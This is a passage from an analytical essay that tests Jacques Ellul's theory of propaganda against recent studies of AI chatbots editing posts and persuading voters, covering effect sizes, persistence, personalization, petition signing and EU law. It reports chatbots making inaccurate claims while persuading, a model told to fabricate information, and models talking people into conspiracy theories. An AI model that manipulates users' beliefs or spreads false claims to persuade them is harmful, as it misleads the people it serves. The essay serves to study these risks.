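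Tsirtsis and colleagues also modeled what happens when such edits accumulate. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they began with and the posts they read, after AI has edited those posts. Call the weight on the original opinion λ, or stubbornness. The edit keeps a fraction m of the writer's opinion and fills in the rest from a fixed opinion of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, then:

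shift in average opinion = effect of one edit × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In an example with invented numbers, average opinion starts at 0.5, the AI's fixed opinion is 0.8, and m is 0.9. A single round of editing moves the average post from 0.5 to 0.53. With λ at 0.3, average opinion settles at about 0.56, a shift nearly twice as large as that from one round of editing. With λ at 0.1, it settles at about 0.64, a shift nearly five times as large. The shift grows because people read slightly altered posts, adjust their opinions a little, and write new posts that the software alters again.

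The simulations combined a real network of Twitter connections with invented opinions, and 60 percent of users edited their posts through Gemma 3. The long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the effect of one edit, a ratio that sounds alarming partly because one edit changes so little. The simulated users average whatever they read, and they never become suspicious or change the subject. The simulations give a precise form to Ellul's claim that small influences add up over years, but they can't confirm it, because the way influences add up is built into the model.

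### Does the influence become deliberate?

Ellul thought that sociological propaganda begins unintentionally and later becomes deliberate, as when the film industry wrote a code for the content of its films. Researchers can check this claim against language models, because governments and companies have written down their intentions.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They required providers to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. China imposed deliberate control almost as soon as the technology appeared, so its case doesn't follow Ellul's sequence.

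The rule also seems easier to enforce by making models stay silent than by making them persuade. In *DeepSeeking Truth*, the journalist Alex Colville notes that people testing DeepSeek, a Chinese model, tend to ask about Tiananmen, Tibet and Taiwan, where it hedges or refuses to answer. A refusal is censorship that a user can see. Integration propaganda would more likely appear in how the model describes a good career or a well-run city. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes C-Eval, a Chinese test for language models, as a benchmark meant to keep models "lawful." But C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions on 52 subjects, so a high score mostly reflects general knowledge.

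The United States comes closer to Ellul's sequence. *IssueBench* (2025) measured bias with 2.49 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues, and on a subset of 20 issues every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. This bias could have come from the training text or the raters without anyone planning it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it was meant to keep out.

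So an influence that may have been accidental became a matter of policy. But the film industry wrote its own code, whereas the order came from outside the AI companies and tried to reverse a tendency the government disliked. The order also covered only what the government buys, although a company may find it simpler to sell everyone the same model. The American case supports a weaker claim than Ellul's: once people notice an influence, they will fight over who controls it.

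Companies can change a model's slant much more simply. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that has Grok explain a post to readers. Using X's published instructions, they had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, and another language model classified the 1,170 resulting claims. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. Of the claims about pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4 percent opposed it.

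The researchers then removed X's instructions one at a time and found that the imbalance depended on the instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unfashionable). The instruction doesn't mention abortion. Whoever wrote it clearly wanted a certain attitude, but may or may not have foreseen how that attitude would affect output about abortion. Ellul's division between deliberate and involuntary influence has no obvious place for someone who chooses an attitude but not the opinions that result from it.

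Well-intentioned changes raise the same problem. *Playing with the dials of belief* gives a hypothetical example of a company that makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. If earlier training had treated anger about policing as unsafe, the change might dampen that anger but not anger about taxes. The paper rightly adds that outsiders can see little of how companies choose such settings or how often they change them.

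European law has trouble with these cases because, like the definition of slopaganda, it relies on intent. The EU's AI Act counts a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence an election or how people vote. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a tool for polishing posts has no such purpose, so it falls outside the category whatever its effect on opinion.

### Users who can answer back

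Unlike someone watching an American film, a chatbot user can object to an assumption, ask for the opposing case or try another company's model. Models differ in how much they change a text's meaning, and in the essays on self-driving cars, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed it most and Anthropic's Claude Haiku least. When Tsirtsis and colleagues put an ideological viewpoint at the start of the prompt, the bias moved with it, and the tilt in favor of abortion became a tilt against it when the viewpoint was conservative enough. Users who know about the tilt can correct it this way, though a platform could also use the method to introduce a tilt of its own.

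The heavy users' neutral essays can also count against the idea that models spread a single opinion, since many people want chatbots to give both sides. Ellul also counted indifference as a success for propaganda, but if endorsement and neutrality both confirm his theory, neither is evidence for it.

Autocomplete leaves much less room for questions. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who use a model inside an email program usually can't give it instructions and can only accept or refuse what it offers. But refusing is common. Of the 55 people whom Abdulhai and colleagues offered a chatbot, 28 used it lightly or not at all for the writing itself, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the other participants were with theirs.

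## Personalized persuasion in conversation with AI

Ellul wrote that "Propaganda ceases where simple dialogue begins." Taken alone, this sentence excludes chatbots from his theory, because they do little except hold dialogues. His reasons were that winning people over one at a time takes too long and that a person apart from any crowd resists too strongly to adopt new convictions. The first reason no longer holds when software can talk to thousands of people at once. Researchers have now tested something close to the second on tens of thousands of people.

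### The canvasser at the door

Ellul soon narrows what he means by dialogue, which apparently needs two people who speak for themselves. A door-to-door canvasser doesn't speak in his own name or use his own arguments, and the householder is just one of all the people the organization is visiting. "No relationship exists here between man and man," Ellul wrote. Canvassing is therefore mass propaganda, even though it reaches people one at a time.

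A campaign chatbot closely resembles Ellul's canvasser. Convos, a company that works for political campaigns, sends mass texts in the hope of starting conversations with a chatbot (Deseret News, 2026). The chatbot draws only on the candidate's website, past remarks or favorite talking points. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that such bots talk with thousands of potential voters at once and collect data on what each one wants. This gives voters some influence over the campaign, which Ellul's canvasser didn't, but the campaign can use what it learns to adjust its pitch without changing any policy.

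A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. If someone asks ChatGPT to explain a tax proposal, there may be no organization that wants a particular answer, even if the model's answer favors one side. The experiments below mostly resemble canvassing, because the researchers told the models which side to argue.

### Guided discussion

Ellul's main example of horizontal propaganda was the discussion group in Mao's China, which ideally had fifteen to twenty members of the same sex, age and class. Everyone had to speak. The leader only kept the discussion going, and members sometimes didn't know who he was. "Only in speaking will the individual gradually discover his own convictions," Ellul wrote, and these convictions were always the ones the organizers wanted. He thought this bound people more firmly than a speech would, because they felt they had found the answer themselves, although the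 organizers had falsified the information that led them to it. The drawback was that the method required many reliable group leaders.

Chatbots could supply those leaders cheaply. Some evidence also suggests that people can persuade themselves by arguing for a position. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, each arguing a randomly assigned side. Participants tended to move toward the side they had argued in three of the four kinds of debate, but not when GPT-4 had personal data about them.

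Chatbot users usually do little of the talking. In the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the median participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614, which is closer to a lecture than a discussion. The user also has no group to make a public declaration to, and can leave at any time. Ellul thought guided discussion worked only if members had no other groups to give them a different view, whereas a chatbot user can ask a friend or another chatbot.

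### How far opinions move

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

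Opinions about well-known candidates moved less. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him, according to Science in Poland. Smithsonian magazine reports that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, write that roughly one-third of the effect lasted a month.

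*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In text chats about policy, AI moved opinion 5.9 points further than they did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours on average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

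These results count against Ellul's claim that isolated individuals are hard to influence. But when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Ellul was writing about convictions, and an opinion that mostly disappears within a year was probably never a strong conviction. He also expected the effects of propaganda to fade once it stopped. Nobody yet knows whether weekly conversations would make the change last.

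### Personal data

There is little evidence so far to support the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each person. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the user, such as age, gender, party, and initial opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained models on such data. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones.

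The debates with GPT-4 seemed to show the opposite, but a later correction weakened that finding. When GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, including age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, the model had no clear advantage over a human. The original article reported that GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (the P value was 0.07, not 0.04). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human debaters, but not that the data caused the advantage.

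However, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that messages ChatGPT matched to traits such as personality and moral values influenced people's attitudes and intentions. Taken together, the results still fit Ellul's view that propaganda treats a person "in terms of what he has in common with others." An argument for a higher minimum wage that persuades one voter will probably persuade her neighbor too.

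Ellul added that propaganda must nevertheless feel personal, and these experiments don't test that claim. A chatbot with no data on the user still responds to what the user has just written, so people in the "unpersonalized" groups may also have felt personally addressed. The experiments also used little personal data. An assistant with two years of someone's messages would have far more information about them than a survey can collect.

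### Conversation and facts

In the 2025 study, a conversation moved opinion about three points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, an advantage of 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. Part of this advantage may come from length, since chatbots write much more than 200 words in a typical conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

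In the contest with the debaters, AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. These conversations had about as many turns as before but contained less information, with the number of checkable claims per conversation falling from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect.

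The evidence on persuasion tactics is a second reason to doubt that chatbots work like Mao's discussion groups. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. In the 2025 study, telling models to emphasize facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they were simply told to be persuasive. But Chen and colleagues found no overall gain from the same instruction, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

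Ellul thought facts might persuade through the general impression they leave. Someone who reads an article on Soviet steel production, he wrote, soon forgets the figures but keeps the impression that the Russians are amazing. Large amounts of data "do not enlighten the reader or the listener; they drown him." The 2026 study considers a similar explanation, that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. But each claim could also persuade people a little, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If Ellul was right, people should keep the opinion after forgetting the facts, but the follow-up survey asked about their attitudes, not about what they remembered.

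He also thought that information and education prepare people for propaganda. Accusations that the United States had used germ warfare in Korea meant nothing to someone who didn't know there was a war there. Propaganda reached peasants only once news did, and he considered intellectuals the easiest to reach. A chatbot can provide the background and the argument in the same conversation, so it depends less on this preparation. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This is only weak evidence against Ellul, because it measures the lead over humans rather than how far people moved in total, and because everyone in the study could read well enough to take an online survey.

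### False claims

In the 2025 study, another language model with web search rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the settings that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to emphasize facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In Lin's experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

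The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A model that has to produce many factual claims quickly may run out of true ones. Participants in the contest with the debaters were also poor at detecting false claims. Their suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (r = 0.05).

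Ellul held that modern propaganda relies on exact facts, and these experiments partly support him. Lying doesn't make a persuader more effective, but factual errors do little to weaken the persuasion, at least during a ten-minute conversation with someone who doesn't check the claims.

### From opinion to action

Some experiments have measured behavior, which mattered more to Ellul than opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

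The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Emphasizing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes. It also got more people to sign, but was the least effective of eight approaches at doing so. This supports Ellul's complaint that attitudes are a poor guide to conduct. But with only 15 versions compared in the first experiment and eight in the second, a moderate link between attitudes and action could have gone undetected.

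The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Ellul had asked why people always think of propaganda as a device for changing opinions, when it is also "a means of reinforcing opinions, of transforming them into action." The signing result is the clearest support for him in any of the chatbot experiments, and studies that measure only opinion would not detect it.

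The canvassers also competed with AI to raise money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for years. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away a small bonus or signing a petition is also a much smaller act than the work, sacrifice and obedience that Ellul had in mind.

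### Outside a paid survey

All the participants in the petition and canvasser experiments were paid, and most voters wouldn't spend fourteen minutes discussing policy with a campaign's software. This is a stronger objection than any doubt about the size of the effects. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's impact depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how persuasive it is per person. However, participants in the 2025 study continued for seven exchanges on average, even though they could stop after two and still get their fee.

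Advertising offers a rough guide to how much of a chatbot's effect might last outside a survey, because advertisements shown in surveys also have a captive audience. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Vargiu and Nai report that advertising in actual campaigns shifts vote choices by less than one point. If chatbots lose as much of their effect outside the survey as advertisements do, a ten-point shift might shrink to one point or less. They could lose even more, since voters have to choose to answer a text message but may see a commercial without choosing to.

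Vargiu and Nai also point out that voters hear many competing messages. A rival campaign can run its own chatbot or attack the other side's. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, so calling it biased might be an effective attack. Ellul denied that rival propagandas cancel each other out. These experiments can't show whether he was right because they mostly exposed people to one side.

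Ellul thought propaganda had to use every medium together and reach every part of life, so he would not have counted a single chat as propaganda, however persuasive it was. The chatbot would matter as one of many influences pushing people in the same direction.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

In the study of perceived bias, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, a purpose many people would approve of. Its instructions were to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) similarly found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues found that language models can also persuade people to believe such theories.

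Ellul's theory does not easily distinguish these cases, because he did not use truth as a test for propaganda. In both the economics experiment and Mao's discussion groups, someone had decided on the right answer before the conversation began. A defender of the experiment would reply that the economists' view is better supported and that ChatGPT had to argue for it honestly, while Mao's organizers falsified their information. That is a good reply, but it depends on a standard of accuracy that Ellul's definition does not supply.

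Ellul suggests another way to distinguish them. He called critical thinking and "full and objective information" the best weapons against propaganda, so one could ask whether people who have talked with the chatbot are better at judging the next claim they meet, including a false one from the same chatbot. If someone gives up a conspiracy theory only because the chatbot made several dozen claims that he couldn't check, another chatbot might bring him back to it the same way.

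### What the European ban covers

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, since February 2025. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The same harm requirement applies to a related ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that distort their behavior.

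The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behavior, even if their makers didn't intend it. This makes it broader than the Act's high-risk category for election tools, which depends on intended use. But a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate with accurate facts would probably remain legal. A chatbot that makes false claims as a side effect of producing so many facts is a harder case, since it may not be "purposefully" deceptive. It is also difficult to describe voting for a different candidate as significant harm to anyone. And if influence builds up over hundreds of mild conversations, perhaps none of them would meet the conditions on its own.

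The Act also requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Knowing this may not make them harder to persuade. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that an AI would try to change their minds, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it often succeeded. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further toward its side than people who thought it was human, though some may have guessed that it was an AI because its arguments were so good.
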